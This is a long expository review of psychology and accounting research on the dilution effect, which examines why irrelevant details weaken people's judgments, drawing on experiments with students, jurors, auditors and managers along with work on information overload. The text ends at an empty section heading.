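Most explanations start from how the irrelevant detail affects a judgment. Sanborn and colleagues, however, found that their participants made errors only when given the diagnostic fact alone. They suggested that people who have only one piece of evidence fill in the missing piece themselves, in a biased way. Of the hypotheses they considered, this one best explained their results.

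On this account, a reader who knows only about Robert's three hours of study imagines the rest of him to match, perhaps as someone who sleeps late and skips lectures. Learning that he is cheerful and plays tennis replaces some of those imagined details, so the reader's forecast becomes more moderate.

Sanborn and colleagues did not use descriptions of people, so applying their explanation to such descriptions is a guess. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, an earlier account of the research, says that participants estimated likelihood ratios for simple perceptual stimuli. The explanation also can't account for every case of dilution. In the bead task, people underrated the opening pair of white beads by 15 points, so they had no exaggerated belief to correct when they saw the later beads, but their judgments still fell.

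### Details that fail to confirm

A detail can affect readers without confusing them. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, studied people judging whether a product would provide a benefit they wanted. Irrelevant information weakened their belief that it would, even after they had acknowledged it was irrelevant. But this happened only when they read the information with the benefit in mind.

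Meyvis and Janiszewski propose that shoppers look for signs that a product will work and sort what they read into information that confirms this and information that does not. Suppose you want a toothpaste that prevents cavities, and you read that one brand contains fluoride and comes in a blue tube. You count the fluoride as confirming, but you group the blue tube with any evidence that the toothpaste doesn't work. This is a mistake because the blue tube doesn't confirm that the toothpaste is useless either. A likelihood ratio takes both possibilities into account.

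This account implies that the effect of a detail depends on what the person judging is trying to find out. A juror looking for proof of guilt will count the defendant's brightly coloured clothes as a failure to prove it, and should become slightly less inclined to convict. If the juror is looking for proof of innocence instead, the same clothes should make conviction slightly more likely. Averaging predicts no such difference, because a neutral item pulls every judgment toward the same midpoint.

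Consumers who correctly labelled the information as irrelevant still let it weaken their belief, so recognizing that a detail is irrelevant must be a separate step from disregarding it.

### Assuming that every detail matters

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice set out the rule that speakers in a conversation should say what is relevant. Participants who try to use the detail about Robert's tennis because an experimenter mentioned it are relying on this rule. If that is the cause of dilution, the effect comes from applying a sensible habit where the rule does not hold, and it should disappear when people have reason to think that some of what they read is irrelevant.

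Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger argued in 1996 that the rules of conversation contribute to the effect. Igou and Bless tested this in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), using a sales scenario in which people read something good or bad about a product. Irrelevant information weakened the influence of what they had read, but Igou and Bless found no dilution among the half of participants who had learned beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant to their task.

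Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, disputed the result. He reanalysed the original data and found at most weak support for the conversational explanation. His own experiment, with 224 participants, gave it no support, and he concluded from a meta-analysis of the available studies that dilution occurs whether or not conversational rules apply. In his experiment, the effect appeared only among people with a high personal need for structure, roughly a liking for order and a dislike of ambiguity. He took this as evidence that dilution comes from the way people form impressions of others.

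Igou (2007) responded the same year in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defending the original research and pointing to limitations in Kemmelmeier's alternative. The title of Kemmelmeier's reply, *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?*, implies that he considered the objections irrelevant.

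Other experiments give Kemmelmeier some support. In 1989, Tetlock and Boettger told participants that they might or might not find the information useful and were free not to use it. This was very close to Igou and Bless's warning, yet dilution still occurred. Beliefs also weakened among the consumers who had acknowledged that product information was irrelevant, and who therefore can't have been assuming it was relevant.

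Neither side has an experiment that isolates the cause. Tetlock and Boettger gave the warning to everyone, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it. In the sales scenario, the warning may have worked because people who expect irrelevant material sort what they read more carefully, a reason unrelated to conversation. Kemmelmeier's finding about the need for structure applies to one part of one sample, and such results often fail to replicate.

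Kemmelmeier also argued that dilution occurs in settings where nobody would simply assume that information is relevant. An auditor, for example, has to consider that a client may be deceptive. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but an auditor may distrust a client's figures and still assume that each document is in the file for a reason.

Madsen and colleagues designed their mock trial to settle this dispute. If dilution depends on trust in the experimenter's choice of facts, it should shrink when witnesses supply the facts, because people know that witnesses often mention irrelevant details. They found dilution anyway and concluded that it does not have a conversational basis. The effect even looked larger with witnesses. The statement about Siem's clothes reduced the rise in belief by 4.4 points when it had no named source and by 8.7 points when it came from a witness, although both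 figures include chance differences in people's initial beliefs.

However, the woman who reported the threats was a trusted social worker, while the woman who described the clothes was a drug addict with a diagnosis of "paranoid-delusional" personality disorder. Participants may have been reacting to the witness more than to the irrelevance of her statement. In the follow-up study, people estimated how a jury would respond. Of those who commented on this pair of witnesses, 13 thought the second one would make a difference and 11 thought she would not. One wrote that her statement "takes away from the validity of the first witness". Another suggested that the prosecution would lose credibility by calling someone with nothing substantial to offer.

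That last comment is a conversational inference. The participant is now asking why the prosecution mentioned the clothes, rather than why the experimenter did. Attributing the statements to witnesses still implies that someone chose them, because in a trial one side or the other has to call each witness. The study shows that dilution still occurs when the speaker changes, but not that people had stopped reading meaning into the speaker's choices.

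### Accumulated doubt

An irrelevant detail might reduce a person's confidence in their answer without changing the answer. Baranski and Petrusic proposed a model like this in 1998 and called it doubt-scaling. For example, a person deciding whether a flickering grid contains more blue or more orange takes in small pieces of evidence and keeps three tallies, for pieces that favour blue, orange or neither. The process ends when one tally reaches its limit. If that is the "neither" tally, the person guesses. Otherwise they choose the colour whose tally reached its limit, and the higher the "neither" tally is by then, the less confident they are.

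Kohl and colleagues tested the model with their grids of coloured pixels, in which the more common colour made up 52% or 55% of the coloured pixels. For 25 participants, the researchers kept 529 coloured pixels in every grid and enlarged the grid to make room for white ones. Although adding white pixels removed no useful evidence, the proportion of high-confidence answers fell from 59% with no white pixels to 31% when half the grid was white. For another 22 participants, white pixels replaced coloured ones in a grid of constant size, and the proportion fell from 62% to 29%.

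Accuracy hardly changed when a sixth of the grid was white, but it declined as the white share grew beyond that. It also declined in a second experiment, in which 20 people gave no confidence ratings, so asking for ratings did not cause the decline. The errors also fitted the model. If the "neither" tally sometimes wins and triggers a guess, quick answers should become less accurate relative to slow ones as white pixels increase, and they did. Contrary to one prediction, participants in the first experiment were not fastest and most accurate when there were no white pixels.

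Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that simpler explanations are possible. White pixels may act as visual noise or make it harder to pay attention to the coloured ones. They also may not have looked neutral. Participants leaned toward orange when there were few white pixels and toward blue when there were many, and the researchers suggest that white was easier to confuse with orange.

The loss of accuracy complicates the comparison with Robert. People who get more answers wrong have good reason to be less confident, so the white pixels may have made people worse at the task, and they may have noticed this and reported it correctly. But a sentence about tennis does not make a sentence about study hours harder to read. The doubt-scaling model would explain ordinary dilution only if irrelevant sentences add to a feeling of uncertainty as white pixels seem to, and experiments with pixels can't establish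 that.

The idea is useful in one respect, because it separates how strong people think the evidence is from how sure they feel of their conclusion. Most dilution experiments mix the two together. A juror who lowers an estimate of guilt from 70% to 61% may now think the evidence is weaker, or may think it just as strong but feel less sure of the conclusion. We can't tell which from the estimate alone. Asking for an answer and a confidence rating separately, as Kohl and colleagues did, would help to tell them apart in judgments about people.

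### When a weaker judgment is reasonable

Even when a detail has a likelihood ratio of 1, someone's decision to mention it may be informative. Suppose a referee writes only that James has very good handwriting, which has nothing to do with the job. A referee who admired James would probably have found something better to praise, so the reference should lower our opinion of him. As an invented example, if an admiring referee would write such a letter 2% of the time and an unimpressed one 20% of the time, the letter has a likelihood ratio of one tenth. Odds of 5 to 1 in James's favour would then become 1 to 2.

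Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, cite this example from Harris, Corner and Hahn and note that the inference depends on how much the referee knows. If the referee had only ever seen James's handwriting, mentioning it in the letter would tell us nothing about his other qualities.

They themselves study the weak evidence effect, in which evidence that slightly favours a conclusion makes people believe it less, as with the poor sighting in the bank robbery trial.

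Barnett and colleagues argue that such a response makes sense if the evidence comes from someone trying to persuade us. A listener should ask how likely the speaker would be to offer this evidence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. An advocate with strong evidence would use it, so weak evidence from an advocate suggests that they have nothing stronger.

They tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants may each show the judge one stick. One wins if the judge decides "longer", and the other wins if the judge decides "shorter". Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant chose it at random, it is weak evidence for "longer". With all lengths equally likely, the other four sticks should average 5 inches,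 and all five together 5.2. But if the contestant picked the longest stick available, the other four can't exceed 6 inches. They should then average about 3.5 inches, and all five together about 4, so the same stick is evidence for "shorter".

The 723 participants first said which sticks they thought each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. A weak stick backfired among the 485 who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, and who therefore had reason to think the contestant had nothing stronger. Their average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and lower numbers mean disbelief in the contestant's claim. Among the 238 who did not expect this, the average was 50.1, so the weak stick neither helped nor harmed the contestant's case. Because the researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, some other difference between the two groups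 may have contributed.

This excuses dilution best in the Paris trial. A juror who wonders why the prosecution would call a witness to talk about clothes, and concludes that the case must be weak, is reasoning well. The same excuse does little to justify dilution in Robert's case, because the experimenter is not arguing that Robert's grades are bad and has no weak case to hide. It does not apply to the Siena experiment, where a random process, not a person, chose the clues.

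A weaker judgment can also be more accurate even when people don't reason about motives, as it was for Sanborn and colleagues' participants. This is not a reason to add irrelevant details, because when people already underrate a fact, as they did with the beads, weakening the judgment makes it less accurate.

Irrelevant material can reasonably change a judgment, depending on which side presents it. A sensible juror should become less confident of a defendant's guilt when the prosecutor fills time with trivia, but should stay as confident or become more so when the defendant answers an accusation that way, because a person with a good answer would normally give it. If jurors simply average the evidence, their judgment of guilt should weaken in both cases. An experiment could therefore distinguish reasonable suspicion of the speaker from a failure to ignore irrelevant information by giving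 all jurors the same irrelevant facts, presented by the prosecution to some and by the accused to others.

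## Are accountable judges and experts less affected?

Jurors can usually vote without giving reasons, and most participants in dilution experiments answer anonymously about matters in which they have no training. Professionals who weigh evidence often have to defend their conclusions to someone senior, and they have practice in telling important facts from unimportant ones. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to others, made dilution worse in the best-known experiment on students and made no difference in two of three studies of auditors. Experience seems more likely to reduce dilution, though the evidence is thin.

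### The expected interview

Tetlock's earlier experiments had suggested that accountability improves judgment. People who expected to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know relied less on first impressions and had more realistic confidence in their answers, apparently because they thought about the evidence in a more complex way. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that this extra thought would make judgments worse when most of the information was irrelevant.

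They gave 160 undergraduates two tasks. In one, the students predicted Robert's grades. In the other, they read about David, the psychotherapy patient, and rated on the 11-point scale how likely he was to be a child abuser. Some learned that David had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others that he wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a local school. The irrelevant details, which had passed the same pretests as those about Robert, were that David had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing, rarely backed down on a matter of principle and liked to tell jokes.

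Before the students read any of this, the experimenter promised half of them complete confidentiality and said that even he would not know their answers. The other half learned that researchers would interview them afterwards about the kinds of information people use to form impressions of others, and signed a form allowing researchers to tape the interview.

Some students received only the diagnostic facts. Others also received either the irrelevant details, more facts pointing the same way (the idle Robert finds his courses boring), or facts pointing the other way (he finds them extremely interesting). The table shows the average distance between the students' predictions and the neutral answer.

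| Information | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts alone | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With facts pointing the other way | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In the grade task, judgments lost 45% of their extremity among unaccountable students but 82% among accountable ones. In the second task, the losses were 38% and 82%.

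Accountable students were willing to make strong predictions, but not when irrelevant details came with the evidence. When they had only the diagnostic facts, their predictions were slightly more extreme than those of the other students, and when they had further facts pointing the same way, their predictions were more extreme still. For David the difference was a full point on the scale. If expecting questions simply made people avoid answers that stick out, the accountable students should have stayed near the middle whatever they read.

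They also barely distinguished irrelevant details from contrary evidence. Their predictions for Robert were 0.11 grade points from the average after they learned that he was cheerful and played tennis, and 0.075 points away after they learned something that conflicted with his study hours. The unaccountable students distinguished the two more clearly, at least for David, where the corresponding figures were 1.45 and 0.15.

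### Reading meaning into trivia

The students wrote down their thoughts before they made a prediction, and some of the accountable ones treated the irrelevant details as evidence about Robert's grades. One took his failure to date anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial, and counted that against him too. A third inferred from his occasional games of tennis that he had a lot of energy and would do well.

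Two coders scored the notes from 1 to 7 for complexity, giving higher scores to students who considered several interpretations and connected them. When students were given irrelevant details, the accountable ones averaged 2.10 in both tasks, compared with 1.50 and 1.60 for the others. When they were given only Robert's study hours, the two groups scored about the same. Students who wrote more complex notes about the irrelevant details made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks). When the additional facts were relevant, students with more complex notes tended to make more extreme predictions, though that correlation was weaker and not significant.

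This over-reading can't be the whole explanation. Emotional instability and superficiality both predict bad grades, so inferring them should have pushed the forecast for the idle Robert further below the average. These inferences would produce dilution only if different students drew opposite conclusions, or if any additional trait made Robert look less like a typical failing student. The statistics also suggest that something else contributed, because the effect of accountability on dilution weakened but remained substantial when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for the complexity of the notes.

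The subject of the interview may have mattered too. A student who expects questions about what information people use has a reason to use as much of it as possible. Tetlock and Boettger concede this and imagine a participant thinking "the experimenter expects me to use all of the evidence". A student who expected to be asked whether the prediction was sensible might have ignored the detail about tennis. Tetlock and Boettger also expected the effect to disappear with facts that nobody could connect to the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter.

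The size of the accountability effect is uncertain because the groups were small and the difference between two losses of extremity is noisier than a single loss. The standard error of that difference is √(4/20), or about 0.45 standard deviations, so the two losses had to differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance. The second task is weaker evidence than a replication with new people, because the same 160 students evidently did both tasks. Highhouse and colleagues also could not reproduce even the basic dilution effect in the grade task, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the claim that accountability nearly doubles it.

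### Auditors and mixed evidence

Auditors check a company's financial statements on behalf of investors and lenders who can't check for themselves. They estimate the risk that the accounts contain an important misstatement, from fraud or error, and judge whether the company is likely to stay in business. They often use one source for several of these judgments, so information relevant to fraud comes mixed with information about payroll, stock or taxes. An auditor who lets the irrelevant information lower their estimate of the fraud risk may approve fraudulent accounts.

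*Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (Hackenbrack, 1992) was the first study to look for dilution in auditing. According to Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, auditors read a case in which an event had raised or lowered a client's exposure to fraud, together with irrelevant work papers, and estimated how much the risk had changed. They also rated such events without the work papers. The auditors reported smaller changes in risk when the work papers were included.

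Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) report in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* that favourable and unfavourable remarks about the client diluted signs of increased risk more than neutral remarks did, but that there was no such difference for signs of decreased risk. Hackenbrack's comparison has a weakness, since rating an isolated event and rating a year of work papers are different tasks. He put both sets of ratings on a common scale, but auditors may still react more strongly to an isolated event for reasons unrelated to dilution.

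*Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments* (Hoffman and Patton, 1997) avoided this problem by using one task throughout. Each auditor estimated the likelihood of fraud in six cases, some of which included irrelevant information. The researchers told some auditors that their answers would stay anonymous and others that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors. Irrelevant information lowered the estimates in both groups, and accountability did not make the drop larger. Accountability did make the auditors more conservative, meaning they gave higher estimates of fraud.

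In *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing* (Glover, 1997), auditors judged the risk of misstatement in accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company. They first judged eight short cases that contained only relevant evidence, then a long case that repeated the facts of one short case among information about other parts of the business. Their judgments were more moderate in the long case. Accountability again made no difference, but auditors under time pressure showed less dilution.

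The third study of accountability contradicted the first two. In *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) studied internal auditors, who examine the organisation that employs them. The auditors' judgments again showed dilution, and accountability affected both how often it occurred and its size. The level to which the auditors expected to report had no significant effect.

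### Larger samples, mixed results

Later experiments make it less certain that auditors are reliably prone to dilution. Wood (2012), in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, recruited 140 audit seniors, the rank below manager, from the four largest accounting firms. They averaged 38 months of experience. Each read a case about a college textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9. Some versions of the case included facts that nine partners and managers had rated as irrelevant, such as the company's decision to drop one of its 11 holidays.

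Wood expected these facts to lower the ratings, but among the 67 seniors who worked without a checklist, ratings were 0.15 points higher when the facts were included, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only seniors who filled in a checklist of warning signs gave lower ratings, by 0.63 points. Allowing two standard errors, the result without a checklist is still compatible with a loss of about half a point, which would be substantial because ratings based on relevant evidence alone were only about 1.3 points above the middle of the scale.

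Perry found clear dilution among 149 auditors and other accountants. They assessed the risk of three fictitious clients, each with relevant evidence alone and with irrelevant evidence added. The irrelevant evidence lowered their risk ratings for high-risk clients and raised them for a low-risk one. General caution would not have lowered the ratings for high-risk clients, and differences between people can't explain the pattern because each person judged both versions.

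*The Effects of Irrelevant Information and Minor Errors in Client Documents* (Lynch, 2017) placed the irrelevant information in a document supplied by the client. The 97 participants, all with experience in public accounting, reviewed a list of unpaid invoices. They started from a 20% chance that the account was misstated and a plan to check 10 invoices. Some lists had useless columns, such as customers' phone numbers, and some contained minor errors. The errors raised the estimated chance of misstatement about as much in lists with the useless columns as in lists without them. There was no sign of dilution, but groups of roughly 24 are too small to rule out some.

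Accountants who saw the useless columns chose to check more invoices, but their risk estimates did not change. Lynch suggests that they were somewhat suspicious of the extra information and checked more to protect themselves. The columns may not have affected the estimates because a phone number is easy to dismiss as evidence, unlike a remark about a client's character.

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Not just the facts*, Giordano and Victoravich (2024) asked 157 internal auditors to assess a risk involving a company's chief information officer, the executive in charge of its technology. Auditors who read that the officer was gregarious rated the risk as less severe than those who read that the officer was introverted or who read nothing about personality. If the auditors had averaged everything they read, the introverted description should have lowered their ratings too, since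 it was just as irrelevant. Only the detail that contradicted the usual image of a technology chief had an effect, as the resemblance explanation predicts.

Liking might also explain the result, since sociable people are often easy to like. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* describes an experiment in which auditors who felt more positively about a client's managers judged fraud less likely. Giordano and Victoravich adjusted statistically for how warm the executive seemed, which makes this explanation less plausible, but the adjustment depends on how well the warmth ratings measured liking.

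### Looking for dilution in real audits

The clients in these experiments were fictitious, and no auditor risked a lawsuit by judging wrongly. Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, therefore used field records to study judgments about the risk of misstatement in accounts receivable.

In a laboratory, a researcher can remove the irrelevant details and see whether the judgment changes, but nobody can repeat a finished audit without those details. Researchers using archival records can instead compare many audits, estimating how closely the auditors' risk assessments follow the signs that actually predict misstatements. If dilution occurs, the assessments should follow those signs less closely when the file also contains signs that predict nothing.

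These auditors knew their clients and had reputations at stake, so evidence of dilution in their judgments would show that the pattern exists outside the laboratory. It would not establish the cause, because complicated companies produce more material of every kind and are harder to judge, and a good auditor might rightly put less trust in any single sign. It is also hard to tell which signs were useless, because a researcher can judge that only from the misstatements that somebody found, and an audit that misses an error leaves no record of it.

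### Less time, less dilution

Glover explained his finding about time pressure by suggesting that auditors with little time filter what they read and concentrate on what matters most. Perry connects this with the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook's 1959 theory that stress narrows the range of information people use. If the irrelevant items drop out first, the judgment improves, even though hurrying usually makes work worse.

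The finding also fits the notes that Tetlock and Boettger's students wrote, since those who worked hardest on the irrelevant details made the most diluted predictions. In both experiments, dilution seems to come from effort spent on irrelevant details, whether people made that effort because they expected an interview or because they had time to spare.

But a deadline is a poor remedy. Glover measured whether irrelevant information changed auditors' judgments, not whether time pressure made them overlook anything important. Perry describes a 2000 experiment by Braun in which auditors had to record possible errors in a company's inventory. Time pressure didn't harm their performance on this main task, but it made them worse at noticing characteristics of the client that might indicate fraud, because they filtered out information that was peripheral to the task. McDaniel found in a 1990 experiment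 that time pressure reduced effectiveness on the main task as well.

Moderate pressure also doesn't remove dilution altogether. Perry asked everyone to work as quickly as possible, allowing about three minutes a case, and still found dilution. She also gave some participants a heavier workload by having them assess more clients first, but this had no consistent effect. She suggests that stress may help up to a point and then do harm, but almost any result could fit that theory if the point is unknown.

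### Why did accountability affect students more than auditors?

The students expected questions about what information people use, which gave them a reason to find a use for every detail. Hoffman and Patton's auditors expected, at most, to defend a fraud estimate to experienced colleagues. Those colleagues would hardly be impressed by an argument based on trivia, so the auditors had a reason to leave some details out.

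The auditors in the anonymous condition may also have felt more accountable than the students did. Lynch points out that more senior auditors, managers, partners and sometimes regulators review a junior auditor's work. Someone used to that may prepare every judgment as if it will be reviewed, and a promise of anonymity in one experiment is unlikely to undo the habit. If so, the experiment compared accountable auditors with slightly more accountable ones, and one would expect a small difference.

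Accountability can also push judges toward the safer answer. For an auditor, missing a fraud is usually the more dangerous mistake, so accountability raises estimates of fraud. That increase can offset dilution without reducing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that irrelevant material lowers an anonymous auditor's estimate of fraud from 7 to 6, and that accountability adds one point to every estimate. The same material then lowers an accountable auditor's estimate from 8 to 7. The loss is still one point, but the final estimate matches the 7 that an anonymous auditor would have reached from the relevant facts alone. This offset occurs only where everyone knows which mistake is worse, and the students predicting Robert's grades did not know that.

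Chance could account for some of the disagreement, since the groups in the student experiment were small. But Hoffman and Patton found dilution in auditors who expected to justify their judgments, and so did Glover, so making professionals accountable does not reliably remove the effect.

The effect of accountability may depend on what people already know. In the study of auditors' feelings about their clients, accountability changed the influence of those feelings only among experienced auditors. The parallel is loose, because liking a manager is different from reading an irrelevant fact. Still, it would make sense if expecting questions made everyone think harder, but the extra thought mainly helped those who know what to discard.

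### What kind of experience helps?

Shelton (1999) tested the role of experience directly in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*. Each auditor read one case, with or without irrelevant information, and judged whether the company could stay in business. The irrelevant information diluted the judgments of audit seniors but had no significant effect on those of managers and partners.

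Wood attributes the difference to partners' better knowledge of which features predict trouble. A less experienced auditor compares the client with a mental picture of a company in trouble and counts every mismatch as reassuring, even an irrelevant one such as a recycling programme. A partner can ignore the features that don't predict trouble.

Years of work are only a rough guide to that knowledge. Wood's seniors had little more than three years of experience, yet without a checklist they showed no measurable dilution. Lynch's participants averaged nearly ten years in public accounting, and their length of experience did not significantly affect their answers. Shelton could not assign people to be partners. Accounting firms promote auditors partly for their judgment, so some of the partners may have been good at ignoring irrelevant information from the start. If so, ten more years on the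 job would not produce the same result in a junior auditor.

Experience can also weaken the response to a damaging fact for reasons unrelated to irrelevant details. Lynch reviews research in which auditors who specialised in an area were better at ignoring irrelevant data, but experienced auditors were more inclined to believe that an irregularity had an innocent explanation. An experienced specialist may therefore ignore the irrelevant details but still explain away the damaging fact.

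Partners' resistance to dilution has a limited effect because of how firms divide the work. Wood reports that supervising seniors commonly write the first assessment of fraud risk, which managers and partners then review. The people who work through the mixed evidence are often less resistant to dilution, so the rating a partner starts from may already be too low.

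## What does too much information do to managers' and experts' decisions?

An auditor may underrate the risk of fraud after reading the evidence in a short case, but a manager with a long report and an hour before a meeting may never reach the evidence. Research on information overload began with this problem of quantity. Most of the experiments added relevant information, so their results apply only partly to padding, which is true material that has no bearing on the reader's decision.

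### The inverted U

The classic claim is that more information improves people's decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A graph of decision quality against the amount of information would look like an upside-down U. The idea goes back to Schroder, Driver and Streufert (1967). Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation science. They acknowledge that researchers have disputed the curve, but regard it as confirmed.

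The early evidence had little to do with accuracy. *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023) describes a 1965 experiment in which Streufert and Schroder had groups play a tactical game about invading an island. They varied how much information each group received and counted how many of the group's decisions built on one another. Groups of people who had scored high on a test of abstract thinking made more of these linked decisions than groups of low scorers, but both made the most at the same amount of information.

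Linked decisions are not necessarily good ones, since a general can coordinate an invasion well using a bad map. Yet Eppler and Mengis put decision accuracy on the vertical axis when they draw the curve. Hartmann and Weißenberger warn that there is no definite connection between how linked decisions are and how accurate they are, because combining more facts improves a decision only if the facts help to predict something.

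Errol Iselin, an accounting researcher, drew separate curves in 1996 for different kinds of information. A relevant fact reduces the reader's uncertainty but takes effort to process, so adding relevant facts can help decisions at first and harm them later. An irrelevant fact takes effort to filter out and doesn't reduce uncertainty, so decisions should get worse from the first one onward. If Iselin is right, the rising half of the inverted U doesn't apply to irrelevant facts, and the best number of them to include is zero.

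Researchers also disagree about what counts as overload. Under the definition that Eppler and Mengis call classic, people are overloaded when a task requires more information processing than they are capable of. Schick, Gordon and Haka expressed both the processing required and the person's capacity in hours, so that overload occurs when the processing would take longer than the time available. Others say that people are overloaded when they start to use less of the information they have, or when they feel stressed and confused. A manager who calmly ignores half of a report may therefore be overloaded under the definition based on use but not under the one based on stress.

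### Six indicators, then eight

Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, adopted the definition based on use. Their participants used a set of indicators, called cues in this field, to judge whether companies were in financial distress. The researchers increased the number of cues in steps, the last from six to eight. The companies were hypothetical, so the researchers could keep the cues uncorrelated. They could then use regression to estimate how much weight each participant gave each cue, and they counted a cue as used if its weight was statistically significant.

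According to Hartmann and Weißenberger, participants split into two groups. One group used more cues at every step. The other used significantly fewer when they had eight than when they had six, without realizing it. Their judgments also became less consistent at eight cues, meaning that the regression predicted them less well.

The result is weaker evidence for overload than it looks, because Chewning and Harrell sorted participants into the groups by how many cues each person used. A decline in one group therefore partly reflects how its members were chosen. Some people would have used fewer cues at the last step by chance, and the sorting put those people in the same group.

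The number of significant weights can also fall even when a person still considers every cue. If someone gives six uncorrelated cues equal weight and judges with perfect consistency, each cue accounts for about 17% of the variation in that person's judgments. With eight cues, each accounts for 12.5%, and once ordinary inconsistency is added, some of these smaller weights may no longer be significant. A lower count may therefore mean that people dropped cues, as in overload, or that each cue lost some of its influence, which is closer to dilution.

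The experiment also doesn't show whether the judgments got worse, because the companies were hypothetical and there were no actual bankruptcies to compare the judgments with. Studies of real companies can make that comparison, but the companies' financial indicators tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which ones a participant relied on.

### How people cope with more than they can use

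The usual explanation for overload is that attention is limited, so people faced with too much information look at less of it and combine what they see more crudely. Some researchers have tested this by recording which items participants open. In 1983, Michael Shields found that as performance reports grew, people looked at more items but a smaller share of those available. Hartmann and Weißenberger list four other studies in which the share of information used also fell, and treat the decline as an established finding.

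A fall in the share of information people use does not by itself establish overload. Someone who uses five facts out of six, and later seven out of fourteen, is using a smaller share but more facts. The decline still matters because readers who use half of what they receive have a fair chance of missing a crucial fact, unless something makes it stand out.

A cruder way to combine information might be to reject any company with weak cash flow, instead of weighing the cash flow against strong sales and low debt. In 2000, Swain and Haka looked for a shift toward cruder methods in a task about choosing investments for a company. As participants received more information, their searches became less thorough and more variable. They also seemed to switch from comparing all the options on one measure to examining one option at a time, which suggests that they were looking for an acceptable choice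 rather than the best one. But the switch appeared in only some of the ways the study measured it.

Crude rules can push decisions in either direction. In a 2020 study by Roetzel and colleagues, participants received bad news about a project they had already backed. More information at first made them less inclined to keep investing, but beyond a certain amount it made them more inclined. Blocher and colleagues found in 1986 that internal auditors with more information tended to classify reports as high risk, though this depended heavily on whether they saw tables or graphs. Overloaded people probably fall back on a habit, which may be to carry on or to raise an alarm, whereas diluted judgments move toward the middle of the scale.

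### Does accuracy fall?

Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed 57 accounting papers, a minority of which measured accuracy. Their results for people who received more information are grouped below. Some studies appear more than once because they tested several kinds of information, and a few of the increases applied only to some companies or participants.

| What the researchers added | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Rose, then fell | No clear effect |
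|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finer breakdowns of the same data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| More information, kind not specified | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only three of the 22 results have the shape of an inverted U. This count somewhat understates the support for that shape, because an experiment that compares just two amounts of information can't show a rise followed by a fall. But one of the three comes from an experiment by Hirsch and Volnhals in which the rise was inevitable, because participants with the smallest set of information could not have reached the best answer.

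The strongest of the three studies, by Impink and colleagues (2021), examined financial analysts' forecasts and used key words in companies' filings to estimate how much information new regulations had added. Forecasts became more accurate as information increased, but beyond a threshold they became less accurate and took longer. Analysts who had more experience, or who had more time because they followed fewer companies, made more accurate forecasts, and one would expect overload to be milder for both groups. But archival data can't rule out that heavily regulated companies are harder to forecast.

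The results for irrelevant information matter most for padding, but there are only two. Iselin found in 1993 that irrelevant information reduced accuracy, while Rakoto found no clear effect in 2005. However, Iselin classed an item as surplus if its correlation with another item was 0.85 or higher. Such a near-duplicate adds little to what the reader already knows, but it is informative in itself, unlike Robert's tennis. The accounting research therefore provides almost no direct evidence about how purely irrelevant facts affect accuracy.

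Iselin's participants noticed that they had received more irrelevant data, but their accuracy still fell. Like Meyvis and Janiszewski's shoppers, they could identify this data but could not ignore it.

Counting significant results can hide a modest effect that most experiments were too small to detect. A meta-analysis avoids this by combining the results statistically. In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang, Lin and Lin combined 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy. They found that decisions got worse when people received more varied information and when they received more repeated information. For example, adding profit and debt figures to sales figures would increase variety, while adding sales figures for more years would increase repetition. This is better evidence of harm than the table, but it covers only bankruptcy prediction.

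Research on the related choice overload hypothesis is a reason for caution. The hypothesis is that people with too many options become less satisfied or less willing to choose at all. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, although results varied widely between experiments. Having many products to choose from is different from having many facts about one decision, but in both literatures a few striking experiments made the effect well known, and later ones often failed to find it.

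### More confidence without more accuracy

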